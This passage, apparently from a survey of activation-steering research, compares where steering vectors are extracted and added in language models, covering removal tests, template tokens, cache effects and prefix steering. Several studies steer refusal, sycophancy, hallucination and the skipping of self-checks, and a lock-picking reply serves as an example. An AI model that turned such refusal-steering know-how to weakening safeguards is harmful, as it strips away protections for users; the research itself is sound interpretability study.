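- A basis from ordinary tokens throughout the prompt, with as many states as the decode basis. If removing it during the reply does as much damage, the main result is about the variety of tokens. If it does little, something about replies matters.
- A basis from one generated token per reply, with as many states as the prompt basis. If it still does much more damage than the prompt basis, sample size can't be the reason.
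- A basis from replies that another model wrote, placed in the assistant's turn and processed by teacher forcing. If it does as much damage as one from the model's own replies, the assistant's turn or the kind of text matters, and the model need not have written it. (Teacher forcing over the model's own replies would only reproduce the decode basis.)

The removal tests in *DecodeShare* include none of these, but three other studies compare the relevant kinds of text by different measures. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined programming problems and the solutions that models wrote, using many prompt tokens instead of only the last. It measured how closely the distances between hidden states resemble distances along the branches of a tree. The median score was 0.665 for the prompt and 0.676 for the generated code in a base model, and 0.422 and 0.423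 in a model trained on code. So at least one general property barely changes between prompt and reply when both samples contain many tokens. But two sets of states can have the same shape and lie along entirely different directions, so this is little evidence about removal.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a change that is harder to explain by the variety of tokens. They grouped the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by how unlikely the model had rated the latest token, and by how uncertain its prediction of the next one was. The groups' average states formed curves. They then replaced the assistant's turns with replies by a small Qwen model, keeping the chat format the same. The curves for the original replies and the Qwen replies lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both samples came from many positions in the assistant's turn, so the difference must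 come from the content of the replies.

This is some evidence that a basis from a model's own text could differ from one estimated on other text, even with equally varied tokens, but not that the difference matters for removal. When G. and Lindsey pushed states along the curve for uncertainty on the model's own text, the model's actual uncertainty changed by only 0.04 nats over a range of 0.93. Llama's uncertainty is also far lower on its own text than on web text, with a median of 0.02 nats against 1.74. The few uncertain tokens in its own replies may therefore differ in kind from those in another model's replies.

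In the third comparison, by Wang and colleagues, averaging over many tokens helped in the reply but not in the prompt. However, that comparison concerned the content of a caption, and digits and line breaks should be much easier to recognise at any position.

Even a clear result for the shared subspace would not show what happens to a direction for honesty or refusal. Shao and colleagues chose directions that were active in every task, whereas a researcher who wants an honesty direction looks for one that separates honest from dishonest examples and tries to exclude everything else. Shao and colleagues also measured the accuracy of answers, and intervening on a concept direction could change what the model says about itself, for example, without affecting accuracy. Zou and colleagues successfully steered a model's writing with a direction from the last token of a template.

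### Testing steering vectors on the prompt or on the reply

The rest of the paper deals with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's states. On three yes/no or sentiment tasks, the part of the steering vector inside the shared subspace had 39 to 41% of the vector's length. An early abstract for *DecodeShare* presented removing this part as a simple way to make steering less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The final paper is more cautious, and the results justify that. Removing it improved the worst case on the sentiment task but made the worst case worse on the other two.

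A vector that makes Llama 2 write like a pirate shows the same trade-off. With the unmodified vector, replies contained 0.09 pirate words on average. The average rose to 0.40 when the researchers removed the vector's overlap with the 16 main directions of ordinary generated text, but fell to 0.04 when they removed its overlap with 128, apparently because the larger removal also took out part of the style.

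Shao and colleagues also asked how to choose among many candidate vectors. They scored 260 of them in a preliminary test, applying each during either prefill or decoding, then measured how useful each was on held-out examples during decoding. The table gives the correlation between the preliminary score and later usefulness.

| Candidate vectors | Number | Tested during prefill | Tested during decoding |
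|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 32 | −0.370 | 0.700 |
| Derived from instructions | 64 | 0.172 | 0.767 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 | −0.064 | 0.594 |
| Diagnostic directions | 100 | 0.065 | 0.700 |

Tests during decoding predicted a vector's usefulness fairly well in every group. Tests during prefill predicted almost nothing, and for contrastive activation addition they tended to rank the worse vectors higher. Both columns use the same vectors, so this experiment compares where vectors are applied, not where they are extracted. It gives no reason to think that a vector extracted from a prompt will fail in a reply. The prefill correlations are probably low because changes during prefill had little effect, as in the removal experiment, so the differences between vectors would be mostly noise.

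The practical benefit was small. The vector that the decoding test selected raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average, while the one that the prefill test selected lowered it by 0.2. A test that applied the vector in both phases did no better than the prefill test. The paper also reports regret, which usually means the gap between the selected vector and the best one available. Regret was 0.3 points for the decoding test and 1.6 for the prefill test, which implies that the best available vector would have raised accuracy by about 1.4 points.

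The flip rate was 8.3% for the decoding test and 75% for the prefill test. Shao and colleagues do not define this measure, but it is probably the share of selections in which a vector that helped in the preliminary test did harm in use, or the reverse. If each test involved twelve selections, the percentages would correspond to one and nine flips, a difference of only eight selections.

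## Where to collect the activations for a steering vector

Computing a steering vector requires choosing a text to run the model on and which of its tokens to take hidden states from. In a direct comparison, the last prompt token gave better steering vectors on average than finished answers did. The reason is less clear, because the texts in that comparison differed in more than token position. The removal results in *DecodeShare* might instead suggest using generated tokens, since the vector will later change those.

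### Six sources for the same vector

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues varied only the source of the hidden states in their steering procedure. They used chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 20 target behaviours fell into four families: mentioning a thing such as coffee or a cat (11 targets), adopting a mood or style such as anger or heavy use of emoji (7), refusing to answer (1) and giving nonsensical answers (1).

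They computed each vector from 16 source texts and added it only during generation, while the model answered 70 to 100 unrelated questions such as "What supports creativity?" A larger Qwen model judged whether each answer was readable and showed the target behaviour, so a repetitive answer such as "cat cat cat" counted as a failure. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87% of 400 answers.

For the emoji target, the prompt-only text contains an instruction to use many emoji and a question. The answer-only text is a reply full of emoji, and the combined text contains the instruction, question and reply. From each text, the researchers took either the state at the last token or the average over all tokens. The table shows the success rates, averaged over the four families and over four or five ways of turning the states into a vector.

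| Source text | States used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
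| Answer only | Average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Averaging activations over emoji-filled replies alone produced the emoji vector with the lowest score. Because this text also lacked the instruction, the result doesn't show that answer positions are bad. Restoring the prompt and averaging over all the tokens in both raised the success rate to 0.426, and on Qwen this source beat the last prompt token.

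That average mixes prompt tokens with answer tokens. None of the six sources averages over the answer alone while the instruction is still in the context, which would be the most direct test of whether generated tokens are a good place to collect activations. Ye and colleagues mention that a 2025 study of persona vectors by Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion from theirs for a small set of personality traits.

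The two last-token sources that include the prompt allow a cleaner comparison, because both texts contain the instruction. The success rate is 0.476 before the answer and 0.248 after it. But the results for Gemma, which the paper breaks down by family, are mixed. The state after the answer was worse for style (0.46 against 0.76) and much worse for refusal (0.04 against 0.48), but better for mentioning things (0.69 against 0.52) and for nonsense (0.70 against 0.58). This may be because a model that has finished refusing has no more of the refusal to produce, while one that has just mentioned coffee may well mention it again.

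### The method, the search and the judge

The best source also depends on how the researcher turns the states into a vector. The table shows this for Gemma.

| Method | Last prompt token | Average over prompt and answer | Average over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of target examples | 0.206 | 0.361 | 0.277 |
| Difference of means | 0.767 | 0.786 | 0.324 |
| Main direction of variation in the differences | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.540 |
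| Main direction of variation in target examples | 0.430 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.702 | 0.532 | 0.207 |

The last prompt token and the average over prompt and answer did equally well with the two methods that subtract examples without the target behaviour. The last prompt token's lead on Gemma comes from two of the other methods. That token was the worst of all six sources with the simplest method, which averages the target examples and subtracts nothing. This makes sense because what the states at that token share is mostly the template and the general form of a question, which only subtraction removes.

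The scores are also optimistic, because the researchers tried several extraction layers, application layers and strengths for each source and method and reported the best result. As a check, they chose these settings on some of the questions and tested them on the rest, with five random splits. The last prompt token still beat the answer-only average, by 0.198 on Llama, 0.287 on Qwen and 0.281 on Gemma, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. But the answer-only average was the weakest source, and the check did not compare the last prompt token with the average over prompt and answer, whose score was much closer.

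A second model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the same outputs far more leniently. The average success rate was 0.84 for steering vectors from the last prompt token, 0.80 for those from the average over prompt and answer, and 0.63 for those from the answer-only average. The order is the same, but the last prompt token's success rate is only a third higher than that of the answer-only average, whereas it was more than twice as high with the first judge.

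### The moment before the behaviour

Ye and colleagues explain the results using the "execution boundary", their term for the point at which the model is about to produce the target behaviour. A state at that point should contain information about what the model is about to do, while a state after it mainly records what the text already contains. They tested this in three ways.

The researchers first wrote texts that stop just before the behaviour. For the target "dog", one of these ends with the assistant's unfinished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Its last token is partway through a reply that the researchers supplied, so this is teacher forcing in the assistant's turn, not extraction from the last prompt token in the usual sense. If the explanation is right, the important difference is between positions before and after the behaviour, whether they are in the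 prompt or the reply.

The texts indicated the target with an instruction, with three example answers about dogs, or with both. Using both worked best, with success rates of 0.389 on Llama, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.625 on Gemma. The instruction alone averaged 0.48, about the same as the original last prompt token. The examples alone averaged only 0.21, barely above the answer-only average, even though these texts also stop just before the word "dog".

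Another possible explanation is that the vector is good because it captures the effect of an explicit instruction, and that the position matters mainly because this effect is strong there. The sources without an explicit instruction all did badly. The second judge's scores support this explanation less clearly, since the examples alone scored 0.78, not far below the 0.90 for the instruction alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably bring the model to the point of producing the behaviour.

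The second test used 16 tasks in which the model maps one item to another, such as a word to its opposite or a country to its capital. In the antonym task, the model has finished once it writes "small" in reply to "big", whereas a token in the middle of an emoji answer is on both sides of the boundary, after some emoji and before others. In this test, all three kinds of text that stop before the answer gave far better vectors than an average over a text that includes it. The researchers scored these tasks by matching strings, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. But the text with the answer was a single pair, "big" and "small", without an instruction or further examples, so it also contained much less information about what the task was. Testing a text with the instruction, the examples and the answer would have shown whether the vectors were worse because of the answer or because of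 the missing information.

For the third test, the researchers computed a direction u from states just before the behaviour and removed it from the answer-based vectors v:

v′ = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

They then steered with v′. The success rate of the vectors from prompt and answer fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama. The success rate of the answer-only vectors fell by 0.03 to 0.07. The answer-based vectors therefore share a useful part with the vectors from before the behaviour, but this doesn't establish what that part represents. If two vectors both make a model talk about dogs, removing one from the other should weaken it, whichever tokens they came from. The vectors from prompt and answer also kept about 60% of their success rate after the removal.

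### Subtracting the end of the prompt

A state just before the word "dog" contains much more than the target. It also reflects the template, the question and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore ran each text a second time without the instruction and examples, keeping only the final question and the beginning of the answer, which they call the tail. They then used the difference

s = h(full text) − h(tail only)

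as the source state. Both states come from the same token after the same final words, so whatever the tail contributes to both should largely cancel.

An ordinary contrast cancels this less well because its negative examples have their own questions and unfinished sentences. Each difference therefore contains the target plus a random difference between two questions. Averaging over 16 pairs shrinks the random part only to about a quarter of its typical size. If the sentences before "dog" also differ systematically from the neutral ones, averaging doesn't shrink that systematic difference at all.

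The table gives the success rates when the researchers averaged the resulting states or differences.

| Model | Target examples only | Ordinary contrast | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction was also best with the main direction of variation instead of the average, but its lead over the ordinary contrast was then only 0.09 to 0.12. These are again the best scores from a search, and the held-out check did not include tail subtraction.

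Switching from ordinary contrast to tail subtraction helps about as much as switching from answer-only averages to the last prompt token, so what to subtract can matter as much as which position to use. Ye and colleagues relate the improvement from tail subtraction to how much of the full state the tail accounts for. The cosine similarity between the two states was 0.82 on Qwen, 0.77 on Gemma and 0.55 on Llama. However, in the table, the gain over ordinary contrast is smallest on Qwen (0.14, against 0.20 on Llama), so this similarity doesn't predict the gain well.

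### When the vector follows the letter

A state just before an output contains a lot of information about the next token, but that token may not be what the researcher wants to control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with multiple-choice questions built from NormBank, a dataset in which whether a behaviour is acceptable depends on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompt describes a scenario, asks how to classify the behaviour, lists the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:".

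In four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers computed a steering vector as the difference between the mean activations for scenarios with different labels, taken at the end of "Answer:". They then added the vector once at the same position in new prompts. This strongly favoured the intended answer, but it doesn't show whether the vector represents "expected" or the answer "C", because either would have that effect.

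To test whether the vector carries the meaning or the letter, they kept it fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. Suppose the vector is meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", which were A and C during extraction. In the test, A now stands for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". The vector should raise A relative to B if it carries the meaning, but if it carries the letter, it should still raise C relative to A, which now favours "normal" over "expected".

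The researchers measured how much more steering raised the log probability of one option than that of the other, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, the effect was 4.63. With the letters reassigned as in the example, the effect was 3.00 for the old letters and −0.33 for the meaning, averaged over the models and three pairs of labels. Across all five possible reassignments, the effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 for the old letters and from −0.97 to 2.18 for the meaning.

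A vector that favoured C also favoured Z when the researchers labelled the options X, Y and Z, and 3 when they used 1, 2 and 3, though less strongly. In Mistral 7B, the effect fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. When the researchers shuffled the rows, the vector followed the option's index in the alphabet or number sequence more than its row on the page.

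Gao and colleagues then collected the activations at the end of the scenario instead, before the question and the options, and still added the vector at "Answer:". The table gives the average effects over the five reassignments, this time as changes in the difference between two options' probabilities.

| Extraction position | Effect for the old letter's index | Effect for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
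| End of "Answer:" | 0.218 | 0.017 |
| End of the scenario | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| End of the scenario, scaled to the same length | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Moving the extraction position earlier removed 98% of the effect for the index. The vectors from the two positions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between 0.03 and 0.18. The earlier position did not give a vector for the meaning either, since that effect was tiny at both positions. The later position therefore gave a strong index effect mainly because the model had already seen the list of options. The scenario's last state may still contain information about what is taboo, but adding the difference of means did not make the model use it.

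Most of the effect came from a small part of the vector. The researchers used gradients to find the 4 to 16 directions in each model along which a small change in the state most affects the choice between letters. The part of the vector in these directions had 15% of its squared length and produced 96% of the effect for the index, while the rest of the vector produced 1%.

On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the four models again followed the index, but Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning. On a third dataset, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average vector followed the meaning under all five reassignments. That experiment also used different layers, steering strengths and prompts, so the subject of the questions may not explain the different result.

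The researchers partly fixed this by extracting a vector under each of the six assignments of letters to labels and averaging them, so that the letters largely cancelled out. The averaged vector had a much smaller effect with the original letters (1.26, down from 4.62) but a larger one when the model had to answer with the words (3.91, up from 2.85). With averaging, three of the four models followed the meaning more than the index, while Mistral still followed the index slightly more.

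Gao and colleagues reproduced the contrastive activation addition vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models rated the open-ended replies from 0 to 10 for each behaviour. The refusal vector strongly raised the probability of the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions but barely changed the refusal score of written replies (−0.13). The sycophancy vector had no useful effect in multiple-choice questions but raised sycophancy in written replies by 1.11 points. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats. It raised hallucination in written replies by 1.60 points, with almost all of the rise coming from the larger model.

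When the researchers swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94 to 110% of their multiple-choice effect. These vectors therefore followed the content of the answers, so the letters do not explain the refusal result. A vector can thus carry the right meaning in one format and still fail to change what the model writes. *Where Steering Signals Come From* avoids this problem by scoring free text, although a vector taken just before the word "dog" may still work partly by making that word more likely.

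### Which token of the template

The choice of token matters even before the reply begins. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compares four template tokens that follow the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. They are, in order, a marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break, which is the last prompt token. The researchers steered towards 512 concepts, using prompts with and without a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". The table gives the percentage of concepts for which steering succeeded, rounded to whole numbers.

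| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Love of a place | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

The last prompt token ranked third of the four on average. Collecting activations three tokens earlier raised the success rate from 12% to 75% for fears but lowered it from 97% to 73% for moods. All four tokens are the same in every prompt and come after the same user message, so neither their wording nor the available context explains why the best token differs between concepts.

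Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is at different template tokens in different layers. Their method, shown in the last column, therefore uses the token in each layer that attends most to the prefix. This avoids choosing tokens by trial steering, which would be impractical with four tokens and 32 layers. With changes to the training labels and the choice of layers as well, about 95% of the concepts became steerable.

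The comparison in *Where Steering Signals Come From* used only one token before the answer, so it may understate how well steering vectors from prompt tokens can work. The result for one model's template may also not hold for another's. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for collecting activations.

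Some properties are better captured by averaging activations over many tokens. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that steering vectors for a language worked better when computed from the average over a text than from its last token, which is often a punctuation mark. Every word of a French text is evidence that the text is French, whereas an instruction to refuse mainly affects the start of the reply.

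The kind of text also matters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for the same personality traits from descriptions, dialogues and narratives. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, vectors from different kinds of text had cosine similarities below 0.5. For each kind of test prompt, the vector from the matching kind of text had the largest average effect. On dialogue prompts, for example, the dialogue vector scored 18.6 and the narrative vector 11.1. The results varied so much between prompts, with standard deviations of 17 to 32, that these differences in effect are only suggestive.

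### From generated reasoning back to the prompt

Directions can also transfer from generated text to the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answer 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and once with a direct prompt that asked for just the answer. They copied the hidden state at each reasoning token, one at a time, into the last token of the direct prompt. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

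For each question, they averaged the recovering states to get c₊ and the failed states to get c₋, and formed the direction

d = c₊ − 0.5 c₋

They then turned the state at the last position of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its length, and let the model continue. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, higher than with full reasoning (69% and 77%). The replies averaged 19 tokens instead of about 200. A state computed far into a reply can therefore be useful at a prompt position, before any of that reply has been generated.

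These figures are not achievable in practice, because the method needs the correct answer to decide which states are recovering, and the model must first write out its reasoning for the question. Having around 200 states per question to choose from also makes it less surprising that some lead to the right answer. When the correct answer to a yes/no question is "yes", any state that makes the model output "yes" counts as recovering, so the direction may simply encode the answer. This is less likely for arithmetic, where the steered model often wrote out short calculations. On school maths problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, with 39 tokens per reply.

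Mehrafarin and Konstas did not find a general direction for "solving the task", which would be more useful. When they averaged the directions over all the questions of a task, mean accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than with the direct prompt. The averages helped substantially only on two arithmetic tasks. On one of these, school maths, the average direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32%, perhaps because it prompted the model to write out steps. The individual directions therefore transfer between positions but not between questions.

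They also don't work as ordinary steering vectors. Turning the state fully towards c₊ once, at the last prompt token, gave an accuracy of 80% in Llama and 82% in Qwen. Doing so at every generated token lowered accuracy to 6% in both. Turning every state this way makes them all point in the same direction at that layer, so the model loses most of the information that distinguishes one token from the next.

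### Why adding can work where removing does nothing

In the main test of *DecodeShare*, removing directions estimated at the last prompt token affected replies no more than removing random ones. Ye and colleagues, however, got good steering vectors from the same token. Both results can be right because the two studies chose different directions and used them differently.

Suppose a model's states have one direction for dogs and another for the general form of an answer. In ordinary replies, the component along the dog direction is close to 0, and the component along the form direction is always about 10. Prompts with and without an instruction to mention dogs differ along the dog direction but have the same form component, which cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. The difference of means therefore points along the dog direction.

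Adding this vector during generation gives every state a dog component it would otherwise lack, and the model starts to write about dogs. Removing the direction while the model solves a maths problem subtracts almost nothing, so accuracy stays the same. Removing the form direction subtracts 10 from every state and ruins the answers, but adding it does not make the model mention dogs.

The procedure in *DecodeShare* also tends to exclude steering vectors, because Shao and colleagues subtracted each task's average state before they looked for directions. If prompts with and without an instruction were two tasks, this step would remove the difference between their averages, which is the difference-of-means steering vector.

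The two kinds of direction can still interfere, because some steering vectors partly overlap the subspace that Shao and colleagues found on generated tokens. Adding such a vector too strongly may disrupt what the model needs to write any coherent text, which could be one reason strong steering sometimes produces repetition such as "cat cat cat".

Neither study shows whether the model relies on a prompt-derived steering direction in its ordinary replies. To test this, researchers could take one refusal vector from the last prompt token, add it while the model replies to harmless requests, and remove the same direction while it replies to harmful ones. If adding it causes refusals but removing it doesn't prevent them, the model can refuse without that direction. So far, adding and removing have been tested on different directions and tasks, with different measures.

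## Where a steering vector is added and how far its effect reaches

Researchers can add a steering vector at the last prompt token, throughout the prompt, at each generated token, or at every prompt and generated token. The choice affects how the vector's effect reaches the reply and how strong the vector can be before the text becomes incoherent. Some vectors influence text generated long after researchers stop adding them, while others act mostly on a single token.

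### Two routes into the reply

In the lock-picking example, suppose researchers add a vector at layer 10 to the states of the question, at positions 4 to 10. The layers above compute their keys and values from the altered states, and the software caches those keys and values. As the model writes "Start with a tension wrench", each new token attends to them. The vector therefore influences the reply even though it was never added to the reply's own states.

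If researchers instead add the vector from position 14 onwards, they change each new state directly, and the layers above turn that state into scores for the next token. Each altered state also changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to. Adding the vector at position 13, the last prompt token, can affect the reply in both ways, because that token's state directly produces the first word and its keys and values can affect every later word.

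On either route, the vector may change which tokens the model picks. Those tokens become part of the context and can sustain the change in the reply after steering stops. Researchers therefore have to hold the text fixed to measure the cache's own effect.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured the reach of a vector that makes a reasoning model skip checks of its own work. Vitenko added it at every paragraph break while Qwen3-1.7B worked on hard questions, then ran the 789 finished answers through the model twice, once with the vector at the same breaks and once without it. About 1% of the 1.93 million tokens came directly after a steered break, and the median token in this group was 793 times as likely with the vector as without it. The vector could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio of the probability with the vector to the probability without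 it was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

The cache therefore contributed little in this case. The ratios may understate its effect somewhat, because a model already assigns probabilities near 1 to many tokens in its own text, and these can't rise much. Paragraph breaks are also a small part of the context, so a vector added to every prompt token alters a much larger share of what later tokens attend to.

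### Four places to add a vector

In their paper on the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, Gao and colleagues compared four places to add difference-of-means vectors in the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They extracted every vector at one position, which they call the last prompt token. This is presumably the end of the answer, because the two texts in each training pair share a question and differ in the answer. At the end of the question, their states would be identical, so the vector would be zero.

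The maximum steering strength for each place was the smallest at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense. Replies had at most 32 tokens.

| Where they added the vector | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The total amount added does not explain these limits. With a 13-token prompt and a 32-token reply, Gemma's limits correspond to totals of 65 for all prompt tokens, 50 for the last prompt token, about 1,600 for all output tokens and 135 for all tokens. The per-token limit is low in the two cases where the vector changes every prompt token. This may be because the model then has no unaltered version of the question to attend to, though the paper does not test this. Steering only the output leaves the prompt's keys and values intact.

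The limits show how strongly the model can be steered in each place, but not where steering works best. A vector at the last prompt token may need a strength of 50 to match the effect of a strength of 5 across the prompt. The two models are also hard to compare. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) notes that the length of hidden states differs between models and layers, which changes the strength needed for steering.

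Many experiments add the vector at both prompt and generated tokens. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, extracted language directions at the last token of sentences that the models only read, then added them at the last prompt token and at every generated token. Adding the Chinese direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B produced replies to English prompts with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. A direction from text the model has read can thus control what it writes, but this result does not separate the effect of adding it at the prompt token from the effect of adding it at generated tokens.

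Steering every token can also damage the model's other abilities. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese in 98% of cases and lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format. With strong steering, the model gave no valid answers.

### When one steered token can stand in for a prompt

A prompt acts only through the start of the context, yet it can guide a whole reply. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when steering an existing token has the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. Their theorem concerns a single attention head. A token with query vector q gives each earlier token j a weight, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

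aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. Suppose the input ends with token n, and a prompt adds one more token p. For steering at n to give the same output without p, it is enough that the steered token makes the combined contribution of both:

a′ₙ = aₙ + aₚ

v′ₙ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

If token n has weight 1 and token p has weight 3, the steered token must have weight 4 and value ¼vₙ + ¾vₚ. A suitable vector exists if some change to the hidden state changes how strongly q attends to the token without changing the token's value. This condition is usually easy to meet because a head's values have far fewer dimensions than the hidden state.

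The result also holds for longer prompts and for several steered tokens. Adding the same vector to several tokens multiplies their weights by one factor and shifts their values by the same amount. Under the same condition, researchers can choose the vector so the totals match those of the longer prompt.

This match holds for one query, but each generated token has its own. It carries over to a later token if that token's query differs from the original only in directions that affect neither how attention divides among the tokens involved nor how much the vector changes the weights. If a later token in the example would attend equally to n and p, the prompt would contribute half of each value, but the steered token would still combine them as one quarter and three quarters, because its value is fixed while the prompt's mixture changes with the query.

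Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most a constant times the distance from the new query to the set of queries for which the match is exact. An exact match tends to be harder to keep with longer prompts. If keys have 128 dimensions, the match for one prompt token and one steered token survives changes to the query in at least 126 of them. With 20 prompt tokens, that minimum falls to 107. Steering more tokens can also add constraints on the query.

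In 100 examples on OLMo 3 7B, the error was very small when the query stayed in the matching set and grew as the query moved away from it. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens. These measurements used the model's real attention, including the normalisation and position information that the theorem leaves out.

The theorem holds the other hidden states fixed and assumes the same continuation in both cases. Matching several heads with a single vector may be impossible, and in free generation the two replies can diverge after one token. The matching vector also depends on the prompt and query. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors for safety had a positive cosine similarity with the constructed vectors in every layer tested, but they may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem makes it plausible that a brief intervention can act like a prompt, but experiments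 are needed to show whether it does.

### Steering only the start

Zhu and Zhu call their method prefix steering. They extract a difference of means at the last prompt token, then add it at that token and at a fixed number of generated tokens right after it. With a prefix of one token, they add it only at the last prompt token.

A shorter prefix can need a stronger vector. To approximate a vector of strength λ at a set of positions S with a vector at the single position j, the theory gives a strength of

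β = λ · Σ aᵢ / aⱼ

where the sum runs over S. If four positions receive equal attention, steering one of them takes four times the strength. The match is exact only if the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test against steering at 128 positions, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error in attention output of those tried.

Zhu and Zhu compared steering only the first one or five tokens of a reply with steering the whole reply. Their main experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: safe replies to harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. They measured the target behaviour, and also accuracy on general multiple-choice questions or on the maths problems. Steering only the first tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and lost less accuracy. On OLMo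 3 7B, steering one token generally preserved more accuracy than steering five, but gave less control.

Full steering achieved stronger control in some cases, and the choice of strengths may have put it at a disadvantage. The strengths tested for simple addition were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. Full steering adds the vector hundreds of times, so it may work best at a strength between two of these. However, gradually weakening the vector, or adjusting it at each token, did not consistently beat steering only a short prefix on both control and accuracy.

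The best evidence that the effect lasts comes from the maths formats, where the model had to end its solution with the answer either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Solutions could run to 4,096 tokens, yet steering at the start still influenced the final line, after the model had written out its reasoning. Prompting worked well for the boxed format but less well for plain text, perhaps because the models normally box their answers.

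Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the altered cache or the generated text carries the effect that far. Researchers could test this with Vitenko's method by taking a steered solution up to its final line, recomputing its cached states without the vector and letting the model finish. If the model still uses the steered format, the text is enough to carry the effect. A return to the model's usual format would mean that the altered states matter.

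These results seem to conflict with *DecodeShare*, in which changes during prefill had little effect. Steering strength may explain part of the difference, since Zhu and Zhu tuned it separately for each prefix length. Mehrafarin and Konstas's strong edit likewise worked when applied at the last prompt token but not when applied at every generated token.

### The same vector at different points of a reply

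In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets most of its benefit from the first generated token. They trained the vector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct maths answers and leaving the model's weights unchanged. It closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. No layer comes after it, so it cannot alter any keys or values, and it affects later text only through the tokens the model picks.

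The vector was added at every step, but it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Putting "To" at the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

The effect is uneven because a fixed change in a token's score matters most when the token is already plausible. If the vector raises the score of "To" by b relative to all other tokens, its probability changes from p to

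p′ = p·eᵇ / (p·eᵇ + 1 − p)

With b = 3, a 20% probability at the start of a solution rises to 83%, while a 0.01% probability in the middle of a sentence rises to only 0.2%.

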